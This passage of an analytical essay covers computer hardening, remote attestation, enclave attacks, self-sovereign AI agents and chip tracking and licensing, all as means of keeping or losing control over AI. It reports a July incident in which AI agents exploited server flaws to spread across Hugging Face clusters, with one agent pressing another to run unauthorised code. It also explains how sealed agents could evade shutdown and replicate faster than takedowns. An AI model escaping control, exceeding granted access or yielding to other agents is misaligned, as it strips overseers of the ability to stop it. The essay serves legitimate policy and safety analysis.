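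s′ < s(1 − q) / (1 − q′)

Suppose q is 0.2 and hardening reduces it to zero. If s is 0.20, hardening helps when s′ is below 0.16, for any p below 1 (if p is 1, nothing is ever lost for good). So the only consideration against hardening is how often hacking would work after everything else had failed.

The argument above assumes that weak machines stay weak, but a capable AI could fix the flaws itself after seizing a machine, as the Conficker worm did with the Windows flaw it had used. Then r would fall to r′ whether or not the owner had hardened the machine, and leaving the flaws open would only have made the seizure easier. Defenders could use the flaws until the AI had fixed them, but that might not be long, since OpenAI's agents spread across Hugging Face's clusters in less than 13 hours.

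### An AI that starts inside

The example assumes the AI breaks in from outside. An AI already running on its developer's machines may not need to break in, so hardening might reduce s only from 0.20 to 0.18. If r still falls from 0.5 to 0.1, hardening raises the chance of a lasting loss from 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 to 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.162.

The July incident fits this objection only partly. OpenAI's agents started on the company's machines but didn't control them. To gain administrator powers, they needed several flaws in the shared server and a publicly known flaw in Linux. Fixing these flaws would have reduced s but would not have protected the 14 exposed Hugging Face accounts. In a separate case that TechRadar describes, a configuration mistake left some of Anthropic's test environments connected to the internet, and its models reached real systems.

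The objection is much stronger for an agent whose job is to administer the machines. It already has the permissions it needs, and secure software would carry out its commands. Reducing s then depends on other measures, such as giving the agent fewer permissions, monitoring what it does, and training it so that it doesn't aim to take over.

Hardening is less certain to reduce r. An agent with administrator powers over a cluster may still be unable to stop people from wiping the machines or turning them off. If these measures account for most of r, hardening will reduce it only slightly. Some of them could be less effective against an agent running in an enclave, a part of the processor that even the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter, but the operator could still cut the power.

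Hardening everyone else's machines helps by limiting where an AI can run. If it can't break into computers in clinics, universities and homes, it has to stay in its developer's data centre, where people know what to switch off, or rent machines from a company that can close its account. This raises p and answers part of Gruetzemacher's warning about AI that has spread to consumer devices.

### Models with weaknesses of their own

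A model can also have weaknesses that don't depend on the machine it runs on. These include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get it to break its rules, and the adversarial examples that protesters use against face recognition. Alignment researchers disagree about whether to remove all such weaknesses from a model that may be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

One reason to keep some of the weaknesses that let people trick a model is that they help testers find out what it is hiding. Suppose a model has secretly broken into a server. Testers can try thousands of prompts on it until one gets it to reveal the break-in, but training that makes the model harder to trick would make this less likely to work. Some people also imagine soldiers exploiting such weaknesses by wearing camouflage that confuses a hostile AI's cameras, although this seems far-fetched.

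But criminals and other AI systems can use the same weaknesses. During the July incident, an agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this as an example of how agents that don't distrust each other's goals can be manipulated, and lists adopting other agents' goals among the four patterns behind the incident. In this case, agents that were harder to influence would probably have been safer.

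The weaknesses may not last long either. A model that could retrain itself without permission would probably remove them, just as it might patch a seized machine. Testers could then rely on them only while the model was capable enough to be dangerous but not yet able to retrain itself. That period might be short, but a warning during it could be very valuable.

A possible compromise is a model that resists almost every trick but has a few secret weaknesses, perhaps including a backdoor that nobody could find without knowing how it was made. This would give the developer a way in that strangers couldn't use. But the developer would have to keep the secret for as long as the model was in use, and the NSA failed to keep its EternalBlue exploit secret.

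The case for robustness is strongest for AI systems that monitor other models, because a monitor is of little use if the model it watches can fool it. It is also strong for models the public can use, since attackers can keep trying new jailbreaks on them. Leaving weaknesses in an isolated research model is less risky because few outsiders can reach it, as long as the isolation holds, which OpenAI's did not in July.

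## Trusted hardware and remote attestation: how root keys give control

Keeping control of a system through secret weaknesses is risky, because somebody else may find them. Cryptographic keys are more dependable. Defenders couldn't forge Conficker's updates, for example, because they lacked the key. Chip makers now build keys into most PCs, phones and servers. These keys help determine which software a machine will start, and they let it prove to a remote party what it is running. A machine can therefore be very hard to break into and still be controlled by somebody other than its owner, which is why trusted computing was a hard case for premise 2, that hardening does not check who the controller is.

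### How a machine proves what it is running

Suppose a hospital rents a server in another city. Before sending any patient records, it wants to know that the server is running the software the hospital chose. A hacked server could send a false answer, so remote attestation uses a report signed by the hardware instead. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024), written by engineers at Juniper, Cisco and the NSA, sets out the steps for routers and similar equipment. The steps for a rented server are much the same.

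In the factory, the manufacturer puts a secret key into a security chip, often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The chip signs data with the key but never releases it. The manufacturer also signs a certificate containing the matching public key and the machine's serial number. Another certificate may authenticate the key that signed this one, and so on up to the manufacturer's root key.

When the machine starts, each piece of software measures the next one before running it. The measurement is a hash of the program's code, so any alteration changes it. The chip stores the result in a register that software cannot write to directly. Software can only ask the chip to combine a new measurement with what is already there:

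new = H(old ‖ measurement)

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The register resets only when the machine restarts, so a program that runs later can add to the record but can't erase what came before. This process is called measured boot. The machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements.

The hospital's computer, the verifier, now sends the server a fresh random number. The chip signs the register values together with that number to produce a quote. Without the random number, an intruder could save a quote from before the break-in and send it again.

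Finally, the verifier follows the certificates up to the manufacturer's root key and checks the chip's signature and the random number. It recalculates the register values from the log and compares each measurement with its expected value.

A toy hash function shows how this catches a changed program. Let every register value and measurement be a two-digit number, and let H be the remainder after division by 97. The measurements are 12 for the boot loader, 30 for the kernel and 07 for the web server. The register starts at 00.

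- After the boot loader: 0012 mod 97 = 12
- After the kernel: 1230 mod 97 = 66
- After the web server: 6607 mod 97 = 11

If an intruder adds a few lines to the kernel to copy patient records, the kernel's measurement becomes 31. The register goes from 12 to 1231 mod 97 = 67, and then to 6707 mod 97 = 14. The chip signs 14, but the hospital expects 11, so it sends no records.

An intruder could defeat the toy version by altering the web server until its measurement was 04, because 6704 mod 97 is also 11. Real registers usually hold 256-bit values, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a match. The final value also depends on the order in which programs are measured. An ordinary operating system starts programs in an unpredictable order, so there may be no single correct value, and the verifier has to check the log entry by entry.

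The quote identifies the software but doesn't show whether it is secure. Fredrikson points out in *Lecture Notes on Trusted Computing* that a boot loader with a serious vulnerability passes the check as long as it is the expected boot loader. The measurement is also taken when a program loads, so it won't reveal an intruder who exploits a flaw an hour later. Formal verification helps with both problems. It can show that the program has no such flaw, while attestation shows that the server loaded the verified program. Secret police could use the same combination to check that a disloyal technician hadn't altered the servers in a provincial office.

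Attestation can also cover an enclave. On a rented server, the cloud company normally controls the software underneath the customer's and could use it to read the customer's data. Intel's and AMD's server enclaves encrypt the customer's memory with keys that the cloud company's software never has. Nvidia extends this protection to data on its AI chips, including model weights and users' prompts, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). But *CloakLM* (2026) notes that the weights sit unencrypted in the chip's own memory, protected only by access rules, because encrypting that memory would slow the chip down too much.

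### Four powers over one machine

Several organisations may hold power over a machine of this kind, and each can do something different to its owner.

| Power | Usual holder | What the holder can do to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying chips | The chip or device maker | Leave the machine unable to prove anything, or vouch for a fake one |
| Signing permitted boot software | Apple on iPhones, mostly Microsoft on PCs | Stop the owner's preferred system from starting, or approve one that spies |
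| Revoking certificates | Whoever issued them | Make a working machine or program unacceptable |
| Deciding which reports to accept | A bank, employer or game company | Refuse service because of the owner's choice of software |

Measured boot only keeps a record and doesn't block any software. A separate feature, called Secure Boot on PCs, blocks any operating system that lacks an approved signature. Owners of most PCs can turn it off or add their own keys, but iPhone owners can't. The signature check keeps malware out of the start-up process, along with anything else the signer hasn't approved.

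Revocation can do damage by accident. In August 2024 Microsoft released an update to block old boot programs with known flaws. The update was meant to skip PCs that had both Windows and Linux installed, but it failed to detect some of them, and their owners could no longer start Linux. They could turn off Secure Boot and repair the problem themselves. If Microsoft alone had been able to change the settings, they would have had to wait for Microsoft to fix it.

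The power to accept or reject reports could give great influence over what people run, though it looks the weakest because a bank that turns a customer away has no control over the customer's phone. If every bank in a country used the same list of approved systems, most people would run one of those systems. A government could gain this influence without any control over the chips by writing such a list for banks, telecoms companies and its own offices.

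One organisation can also hold several of these powers. Under the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a 2023 document from the body that writes internet standards, manufacturers would normally certify chips and supply the expected measurements. But owners can also certify their own machines and accept no others. Fedorkow and colleagues' scheme lets owners install their own keys alongside the manufacturer's, for instance after inspecting the machine in a secure room.

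This weakens Anderson's suggestion that an American president might be able to switch off every PC in China. A ministry that had installed its own keys could keep checking its servers even after the foreign manufacturer revoked all its certificates. The ministry would still depend on the manufacturer for the chip and probably for updates to the code that runs first. A state with its own chip industry might avoid even that dependence, which would be much harder for a smuggling gang or an AI agent on rented machines.

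### The dispute over trusted computing

Trusted computing addressed a real problem. PCs in the early 2000s usually kept secret keys on the same disk as the documents they protected, which EFF compared to leaving a safe's combination in the same room as the safe. Sealed storage fixes this by having the chip release a key only when its registers hold the right values. In the toy example, a user could seal a private diary's encryption key to the value 11. If an intruder then changes the kernel, the register holds 14 and the chip doesn't release the key. A worm that copies the encrypted diary to another computer can't decrypt it there, because that computer has a different chip.

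Critics accepted most of this but objected to other things the design allowed. A software publisher could seal its program's files so that rival programs could not open them. Anderson gave the example of a law firm with protected documents from a thousand clients, which would need signed permission from each client before it could change word processors. He also expected political uses. A dictator's secret police could punish the author of a leaflet by having every compliant PC delete everything she had made on the system, including her children's birthday cards.

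In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman called trusted computing "treacherous computing". He imagined an employee sending a reporter a document proving a crime, only for the reporter's computer to refuse to open it. Nobody would need to break into the computer, because it would be working correctly under rules that someone else had set.

Defenders of the design replied that attestation was voluntary, since owners could switch the chip off or decline to send a report. EFF thought this unrealistic, because if enough websites and services required a report, refusing would still be legal but very inconvenient. EFF's objection looks stronger now than Anderson's leaflet scenario, which also needs word processors that enforce a central blacklist. Attestation makes it hard to substitute a word processor that ignores the blacklist, but somebody still has to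 write one that enforces the blacklist and get people to use it.

The predictions about PCs were also too early. Anderson thought that by 2008 the consequences of turning the system off might be intolerable. In 2015 Stallman himself wrote that the TPM had been a total failure as a tool for copy protection and wasn't dangerous. He withdrew that judgment in 2022, after a newer version of the chip made remote attestation practical.

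### Owner override

In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, EFF staff technologist Seth Schoen proposed a small change to the chip. It would let an owner who was physically present make the chip sign register values they chose instead of the real ones. If the register held 14, the owner could have the chip report 11, and the verifier's checks would all succeed.

The change would keep much of the benefit. An intruder working over the internet isn't physically present, so they couldn't use the override. An altered kernel would still produce a report of 14 unless the owner decided otherwise, so a remote party would learn whether someone had changed the software without the owner's knowledge. A company that owned its employees' laptops would hold the override and could keep checking them.

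But the override defeats every use of attestation meant to restrict the owner. A film company couldn't trust a report that a PC was running its approved player. A game company couldn't exclude cheats, and scientists who send calculations to strangers' PCs couldn't be sure the strangers ran them honestly. EFF listed these losses and accepted them. They look more serious now that so many people rent computers. The hospital doesn't own its server, so an override would belong to the cloud company, whose staff could use it to hide a kernel that copied patient records.

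The override would have equally mixed effects in autocracies. Stallman writes that people living under an evil empire need "a way to lie to the empire's secret police". With an override, a dissident ordered to prove that her phone ran the state's messaging app could pass the check while using a different one. The secret police could also use the override to convince foreign inspectors that a surveillance server was running something harmless. Requiring someone to be physically present would at least exclude an AI agent that controlled a machine's software but had nobody to press the button.

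Schoen himself found a weakness in the idea, which he described in a message to a cryptography mailing list, *Difference between TCPA-Hardware and a smart card* (2003). In his example, a customer and a bank both want to know if the customer's PC is infected. An attacker who has infected it redirects its connection through a second computer, which has its own certified chip. When the bank asks for a report, the attacker discards the honest one from the customer's PC, uses the override on the second computer to produce a clean one, and sends that to the bank. The bank can tell only that the report came from some genuine chip.

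The maker's certificate would therefore no longer be enough, and the bank would have to learn in advance which chip belonged to which customer. Schoen thought this might be an acceptable drawback of chips that could never work against their owners. It would add little work for an IT department that handles every laptop before issuing it, but a lot for a bank with millions of customers.

He also reported that no maker had shown much interest. Some makers objected that fraudsters would talk people into using the override, and he conceded that no design can give owners total control and also protect them from being tricked. This seems right, and telephone scams since then suggest that many people would use the override if a convincing caller told them to.

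An alternative was to let owners check their own machines. In 2007 McCune, Perrig and colleagues, in *Turtles All The Way Down*, proposed a cheap device that plugs into a USB port and shows a green or red light. A bank that detects malware on a customer's computer can't reliably warn the customer, because the malware can display a false page. A separate light avoids this problem. The device also keeps the report away from companies that might misuse it. McCune and colleagues couldn't yet say how the device would tell a legitimate update from an attack, or why its owner should trust it in the first place. It also wouldn't help the hospital, because the server is in another city, where the hospital can't plug in the device or see the light.

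### Phones and PCs since 2025

Attestation has spread further on phones than the PC dispute suggested it would. Google's Play Integrity service lets app developers check whether a phone is running an approved version of Android. Stallman complained in 2022 that an earlier form of the service stopped some banking apps from working on GrapheneOS, a modified Android. In May 2025 Google made the service harder to fool on Android 13 and later by using checks backed by the phone's hardware. The strictest level also requires a security update from the past year.

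A bank has good reason to want remote attestation, since malware with full control of a phone can empty an account. But the check can reject GrapheneOS, which is more heavily hardened than ordinary Android, while a less strict level of the check accepts a phone with old security updates. The check is therefore partly measuring who approved the system.

Remote attestation can shut out less popular systems even if nobody plans to suppress competition. Schoen (2004) argued in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95* that somebody has to pay for the research showing that an unfamiliar system is as secure as a familiar one, which might cost millions of dollars. Developers do this research for popular systems first. Apps then reject the others, which makes them even less popular and gives developers less reason to examine them. A dissident who would benefit most from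 an unusually secure phone may therefore have to carry a second phone for banking.

Google also announced in August 2025 that certified Android phones would stop installing apps from unregistered developers, starting in four countries in September 2026. After protests, it said it would let experienced users bypass the restriction. Registration makes it harder for criminals to distribute malware under false names. It could also make it harder for the author of a protest app to stay anonymous, since a government could demand their name from Google.

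On PCs, Windows 11 requires a TPM, and Microsoft ended free general support for Windows 10 in October 2025. *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7*, released the following month, requires players to have a TPM and Secure Boot turned on, and its publisher verifies this remotely to catch cheats. Schoen had acknowledged in 2004 that most players would welcome such checks. He described Netrek, an open-source online game whose makers wanted strangers to write their own versions but also wanted to exclude versions that cheated. The makers had to approve each version before it could join, so having the source code wasn't enough to play.

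PC owners also still depend on whoever signs boot software. Microsoft's signing certificates from 2011 began to expire in June 2026. Existing PCs could still start after that, but they needed newer certificates to keep receiving security updates for the earliest stages of start-up.

### When governments and registries hold the keys

Chip makers are only one kind of key-holder. A government that obtains the right key may not need to change the device at all.

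Since February 2018, a company owned by the Chinese province of Guizhou has operated iCloud, Apple's online storage service, for customers in mainland China. Apple moved those customers' encryption keys from the United States to China at the same time. Apple said it kept control of the keys and had not built a back door. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the state company's employees physically managed the computers, and that Apple stored the keys in the same data centres. The newspaper found no proof that the Chinese government had read customers' data. But Chinese officials could now demand the data from a Chinese company, whereas before the move they had to go through American courts.

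The iPhone itself was no easier to hack than before, but someone with the key to a Shanghai customer's backup could read its contents even if the phone was fully updated. End-to-end encryption prevents this by keeping the keys only on the customer's devices. Governments outside China dislike it too. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering it to new users in Britain for most iCloud data, after the British government reportedly ordered the company to provide access.

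A browser accepts a website as genuine if its certificate leads back to a root key on the browser's list. In July 2019 internet providers in Kazakhstan told customers to install a root certificate from the government. Whoever held its secret key could pose as any website to customers who installed the certificate, read what they sent and pass it on to the real site. Researchers at the University of Michigan and elsewhere found that connections to at least 37 addresses were being intercepted, including ones belonging to Google and Facebook.

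The government halted the interception in August and called it a test. Later that month Google, Mozilla and Apple made their browsers reject the certificate, even on devices whose owners had installed it. Browser makers did the same when Kazakhstan tried again in December 2020.

This case complicates EFF's principle that the owner should have the final say. Kazakhs had installed the certificate on their own devices, many because their internet provider told them to, and the browser makers protected them by overruling that choice. An owner whom the state can threaten may be better off without full control. But this protection depended on companies in California being willing to defy Kazakhstan, and the iCloud case suggests that Apple may be more accommodating to China, where it sells and makes far more phones.

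The internet's own security systems also rely on root keys. DNSSEC adds signatures to the internet's naming system, and one root key authenticates the keys for all top-level domains, such as .ru and .com. A second system, RPKI, certifies which networks may announce which addresses, under the authority of five regional registries. Both make it harder for criminals and spies to divert traffic. But Benjamin Rothenberger and colleagues warned in 2017 that whoever controls the root keys could use them as an off switch.

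If the root operators published a wrong key for .ru, every computer that checks signatures would treat genuine .ru addresses as forgeries. A signing error on the Russian side had a similar effect in January 2024, making many .ru sites unreachable for a few hours. In routing, a registry could sign a statement assigning one network's addresses to another. Networks that check such statements would then drop the first network's routes. Revoking the first network's certificate would do less, because most networks still accept routes that have no certificate.

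Ukraine asked for roughly this after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. It asked ICANN, the Californian non-profit that manages the root of the naming system, to withdraw Russia's domains, and it asked RIPE NCC, the registry in Amsterdam, to take back Russian networks' addresses. Both refused, saying they had to stay neutral. Their refusal shows that the power is hard to use politically, although American and Dutch courts might be able to compel them to use it.

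The switch would also be incomplete. Russian providers could stop checking signatures or use the national copy of the naming system that Russia has already built. This kind of off switch works best on parties that follow the rules, and a rogue AI would have no reason to. Still, these systems change who holds power, because before they existed, no registry could make a network's routes look invalid to computers around the world by signing one false statement.

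### Physical attacks on enclaves

Attestation prevents a machine's holder from lying about it only as long as they can't extract the chip's secret key. Extracting it can be fairly cheap. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device that sits between a server's memory modules and its circuit board and records the encrypted data passing between them. It cost under $1,000 in second-hand parts, compared with the roughly $170,000 quoted in earlier research.

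Server enclaves encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so somebody who watches the encrypted traffic can see when a value repeats and sometimes work out the secret being used. By also controlling the operating system, Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that underlies Intel's attestation from a fully updated server. They could then sign a valid report for an enclave that didn't exist. They also passed Nvidia's check with a report from another computer while running the AI work with no protection. On AMD's newest server chips, they recovered a signing key from a program running inside an enclave.

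The findings came within weeks of two similar attacks on servers with older memory, according to The Hacker News (2025). One of these, Battering RAM, secretly redirects the processor's reads and writes to different memory locations. These findings support Fredrikson's warning that a single leaked chip key can undermine a whole attestation system. Every verifier that trusts the chip's maker will accept reports forged with that key until the maker revokes it.

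A software update can't fix the underlying problem on current chips. Intel's earlier enclaves for ordinary PCs varied the encryption each time, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Cloud customers needed far more, and the newer design covers up to a terabyte. Intel and AMD say these enclaves don't promise to stop attacks by people with physical access. That limit is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but less reasonable for customers of services that advertise enclaves as a way to avoid having to trust the operator.

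Attackers don't always need physical access, either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on Milan, an older generation of AMD server chips. The attack extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation key.

Together, these attacks shift power back towards whoever has physical access to the machine. A cloud company could read data that a customer had sealed, and so could a government that sent its own technicians into the data centre. Dissidents who rent an enclave in their own country should assume that the state can open it. The attacks don't help a dissident's friends abroad, because they would have to fit a device to the machine by hand.

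Police who seize a gang's server, or engineers trying to retake one from an AI agent, might also benefit, but fitting the device presumably means switching the server off first, which clears its memory. The published attack also needed control of the operating system. It therefore suits an operator who prepares the machine in advance much better than someone who must read a running enclave within minutes.

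Chuang and colleagues report that services that rely on enclaves have begun to accept only machines in known, physically secure places. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also describes guarded data centres as harder to attack in this way. But ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out, so somebody else has to vouch for the building. A customer who chose an enclave to avoid trusting the data centre's operator therefore has to trust the operator, along with any government that can order it to allow physical access.

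## AI agents and AI chips: who can stop a sealed computer?

An enclave on a rented server can keep the cloud company out of a hospital's records. If the enclave runs an AI agent instead of the hospital's program, it can also keep out the people who deployed the agent. US lawmakers and researchers are proposing AI chips that report their location or run only with somebody else's permission, which would limit what the chips' owners can do with them.

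### Keys that the deployer never sees

Whoever deploys an agent normally holds its passwords, and can use them to act in its name or lock it out. An enclave lets the deployer give up that control. The agent's program starts inside the enclave and generates a random secret key and a matching public key. The secret key stays inside, and the program has no function for revealing it. The enclave's attestation report includes the public key. Anyone who checks the report learns which program holds the secret key and that the deployer never saw it, provided nobody has broken the enclave.

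Such a secret key can control a cryptocurrency wallet, which pays out to whoever can sign with the key, and no bank checks who that is. An agent can therefore receive payments and spend them on servers and on access to an AI model. Some companies already sell both for cryptocurrency (Hu and Long, 2026, *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*).

Developers from the AI company Nous Research and two blockchain groups, Teleport and Flashbots, launched TEE_HEE, an AI agent with its own account on X. Phala's *Truth of AI Agent* dates the launch to 29 October 2024. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* explains that the developers wanted to prove no person was writing the agent's posts. Nobody could check this for Truth Terminal, an earlier AI account whose posts a human operator copied onto X by hand. Software inside TEE_HEE's enclave replaced the account's password with one the developers never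 saw, then posted every 30 minutes. The developers published the code so that others could compare it with the attestation report, which included the account's name.

The developers deliberately kept some control. The enclave would release the passwords to them after seven days, and they could unplug the single machine it ran on. TEE_HEE also relied on an outside service to run its language model. Whoever controlled that service could have written the posts, so the experiment didn't fully prove that no person was behind them, though it did show that the developers couldn't log in to the account.

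Spore.fun, also launched in 2024, has agents that hold their own wallets, issue cryptocurrency tokens to raise money, and create successor agents. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes research that found that some of these agents survived market pressure and others died out, and that their descendants came to behave differently from one another. But *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that most such agents have one source of income, typically joke tokens, so a single platform can ruin them by changing its rules.

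### Self-sovereign agents

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can obtain and allocate the resources it needs to keep running, and can plan, decide and act online without ongoing human participation. They describe four levels on the way there:

- At Level 1, a person pays the bills and can end the agent by stopping its process or cancelling its credentials.
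- At Level 2, the agent earns at least as much as it spends, but a single host can still shut it down.
- At Level 3, it copies itself to new machines faster than anyone shuts the copies down.
- At Level 4, it also changes its own code and strategies as platforms and markets change.

The condition for Level 2 is

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period. The costs are for running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed attempts.

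Two examples from Qu and colleagues suggest that agents may be close to breaking even. One agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. A different system reportedly cost about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and that running cost would have about $32 a week left for everything else. But nobody has shown an agent with both, and the blogging agent may not keep earning that much. Qu and colleagues also cite a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the figure is a poor guide to what they could earn now.

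The condition for Level 3 is that new copies appear faster than old ones disappear (λ_spawn > λ_takedown). Suppose, using invented rates, that the number of copies grows by 10% a day through replication while hosts shut down 20% a day. The total then falls by 10% a day and halves in about a week. If hosts shut down only 5% a day, the total grows by 5% a day and doubles in about two weeks. Shutdowns may be less evenly spread than this, though. If most of the copies depend on one model provider, it could stop all of those in an afternoon.

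An agent like this is not necessarily a rogue AI, since its developers may have wanted nobody to control it, but it could become one later. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent seeking revenue would discover that fraud pays better than honest work. Hu and Fangting imagine agents that keep trading after their owners die or lose the keys, and whose behaviour drifts because nobody corrects it. Their paper is design fiction about an imaginary technical standard dated 2035, so it illustrates the risk without showing how likely it is.

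### What can still stop a sealed agent

The company that hosts the machine can still switch it off, but it would have difficulty knowing which machine to choose, because it can't look inside an enclave to see whether it holds a hospital's records or an unwanted agent. It would have to rely on network traffic, payment records or complaints. If the enclave held the only copy of the agent's secret key, switching it off would also make the agent's money permanently inaccessible. A developer who wanted the agent to survive would therefore let it pass its keys to other enclaves.

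The chip maker can revoke the certificate of the chip an agent runs on, which would make it harder for the agent to exchange keys with copies of itself. The agent would keep running, but it could no longer prove that it was in a genuine enclave, so a carefully designed copy would refuse the exchange. The maker would first have to learn which chip the agent was using. Revoking a whole generation of chips would avoid that problem, but it would also disrupt every hospital and bank that used them.

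A model provider can refuse to serve the agent, much as commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face's security team. The agent could avoid this by running a downloadable model in its own enclave, but it would have to rent an AI chip, which would raise its costs.

Running out of money would also stop an agent. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet itself. But companies that issue stablecoins, which are tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar, can freeze those tokens, and trading sites can remove an agent's own tokens. Hu and Fangting add that anyone could revive a bankrupt agent stored on a blockchain, even decades later, by sending it money.

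Qu and colleagues conclude that central control can reduce the number of self-sovereign agents but can't prevent them altogether. They are probably right, because an anonymous developer needs only one willing host. Still, a few poor agents on obscure servers would be far easier to deal with than millions on the largest clouds.

An agent can also be sealed off from its host but still open to control by someone else. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs agents in an enclave. Separate, more privileged software in the same enclave checks each action against a policy the user supplies and records it in a log the agents can't alter. A hospital could use Omega to keep patient records private from the cloud company while limiting what its own agent does with them. TEE_HEE's developers, by contrast, chose to give up control, and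 the enclave only made that choice hard to reverse.

### Chips that report their location

The US generally forbids selling Nvidia's advanced AI chips to Chinese companies without a licence. Officials believe those companies have still obtained billions of dollars' worth of hardware, largely through smuggling networks in South-East Asia, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

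Nvidia's answer is software called Fleet Intelligence. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026) explains that each of Nvidia's data-centre chips has a certificate built in at the factory. The software collects readings such as temperature, power use and network delay, and the hardware signs them.

The delay limits how far away the chip can be. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to go there and back, so a reply that takes t milliseconds means the chip is at most

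d = 200 × t / 2 = 100t kilometres

away. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 kilometres of that server. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can slow a reply down but can't speed it up. A smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key, however, could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer in its place.

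Infobae, again citing Bloomberg, reported in early November 2026 that customers didn't have to share their chips' locations with Nvidia or the US government by default. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out its AI chips to use the software, which can show the chips' locations to US government auditors. The software already covered more than 100,000 chips. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that Nvidia hadn't said when the requirement would start or what would happen to companies that refused.

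The Chip Security Act would make tracking a legal requirement. Lawmakers introduced the House bill in May 2025, and a committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The semiconductor industry's trade association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). He admits they never put it in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it. Nvidia's later decision to require the software abroad makes his account easier to believe.

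On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but it hadn't by early December. As Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out, the Act would let officials discover that a chip had gone missing but give them no way to turn it off.

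### China's complaint and Nvidia's case against kill switches

Chinese officials were already worried that somebody could turn the chips off. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and demanded an explanation and supporting documents (Xinhua, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*, 2025). Washington had allowed H20 sales to resume about two weeks earlier. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*.

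None of this showed that the H20 contained a back door, and Nvidia denied that any of its chips did. But the concern was reasonable, because a buyer can't easily inspect a chip with billions of transistors, and American lawmakers were openly discussing such controls.

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that the company's chips shouldn't have such features. It listed equipment that depends on the chips, including MRI scanners and air-traffic radar. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) reports that David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, called such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The list makes the danger look broader than it needs to be, because a rule could cover only the most powerful data-centre chips. Such a rule would exempt MRI scanners but still affect hospitals that rent AI services.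 NVIDIA also had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese customers.

Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip (CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*). The US government introduced it in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while letting police listen with a warrant. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, later a co-author of *Lawful Hacking*, found that users could forge the data police used to identify which key to request, so the encryption still worked but police couldn't listen. The forgery was possible because the data's checksum had only 16 bits, so a computer could try all 65,536 possible values.

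Clipper is a good example of a government control that failed, but it is weaker support for the claim about hackers, because Blaze's method helped users escape surveillance and didn't let strangers in. A badly designed licence check could fail in a similar way, by letting smugglers run chips the government meant to stop.

### Chips that run only under licence

In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop improperly licensed chips from starting. The Chip Security Act doesn't do this, so he plans a stricter bill in 2027.

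RAND researchers described one way to do it in 2024, called offline licensing. The chip contains a public key, and whoever holds the matching secret key signs a licence of roughly this form:

licence = Sign(chip's identity ‖ licence number ‖ hours allowed)

The chip checks the licence's signature, then counts down the licensed hours and stops when they run out. It rejects any licence number it has already used, so the owner can't reuse a licence. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can load the licence from a USB stick. The licensor can stop the chip without sending a shutdown command, by refusing to sign the next licence.

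Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, proposed by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, are more ambitious. A second processor beside the AI chip would inspect the chip's work and enforce rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. Both would sit in an enclosure designed to detect tampering. The guarantees are flexible because the rules could change later through a process agreed in advance.

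If a rogue AI seized chips with 30-day licences, it could use them for up to 30 days after people noticed, far longer than OpenAI's agents took to spread through Hugging Face's servers. One-day licences would stop the chips sooner, but a hospital's AI service would then fail whenever the licensing office didn't renew its licence on time.

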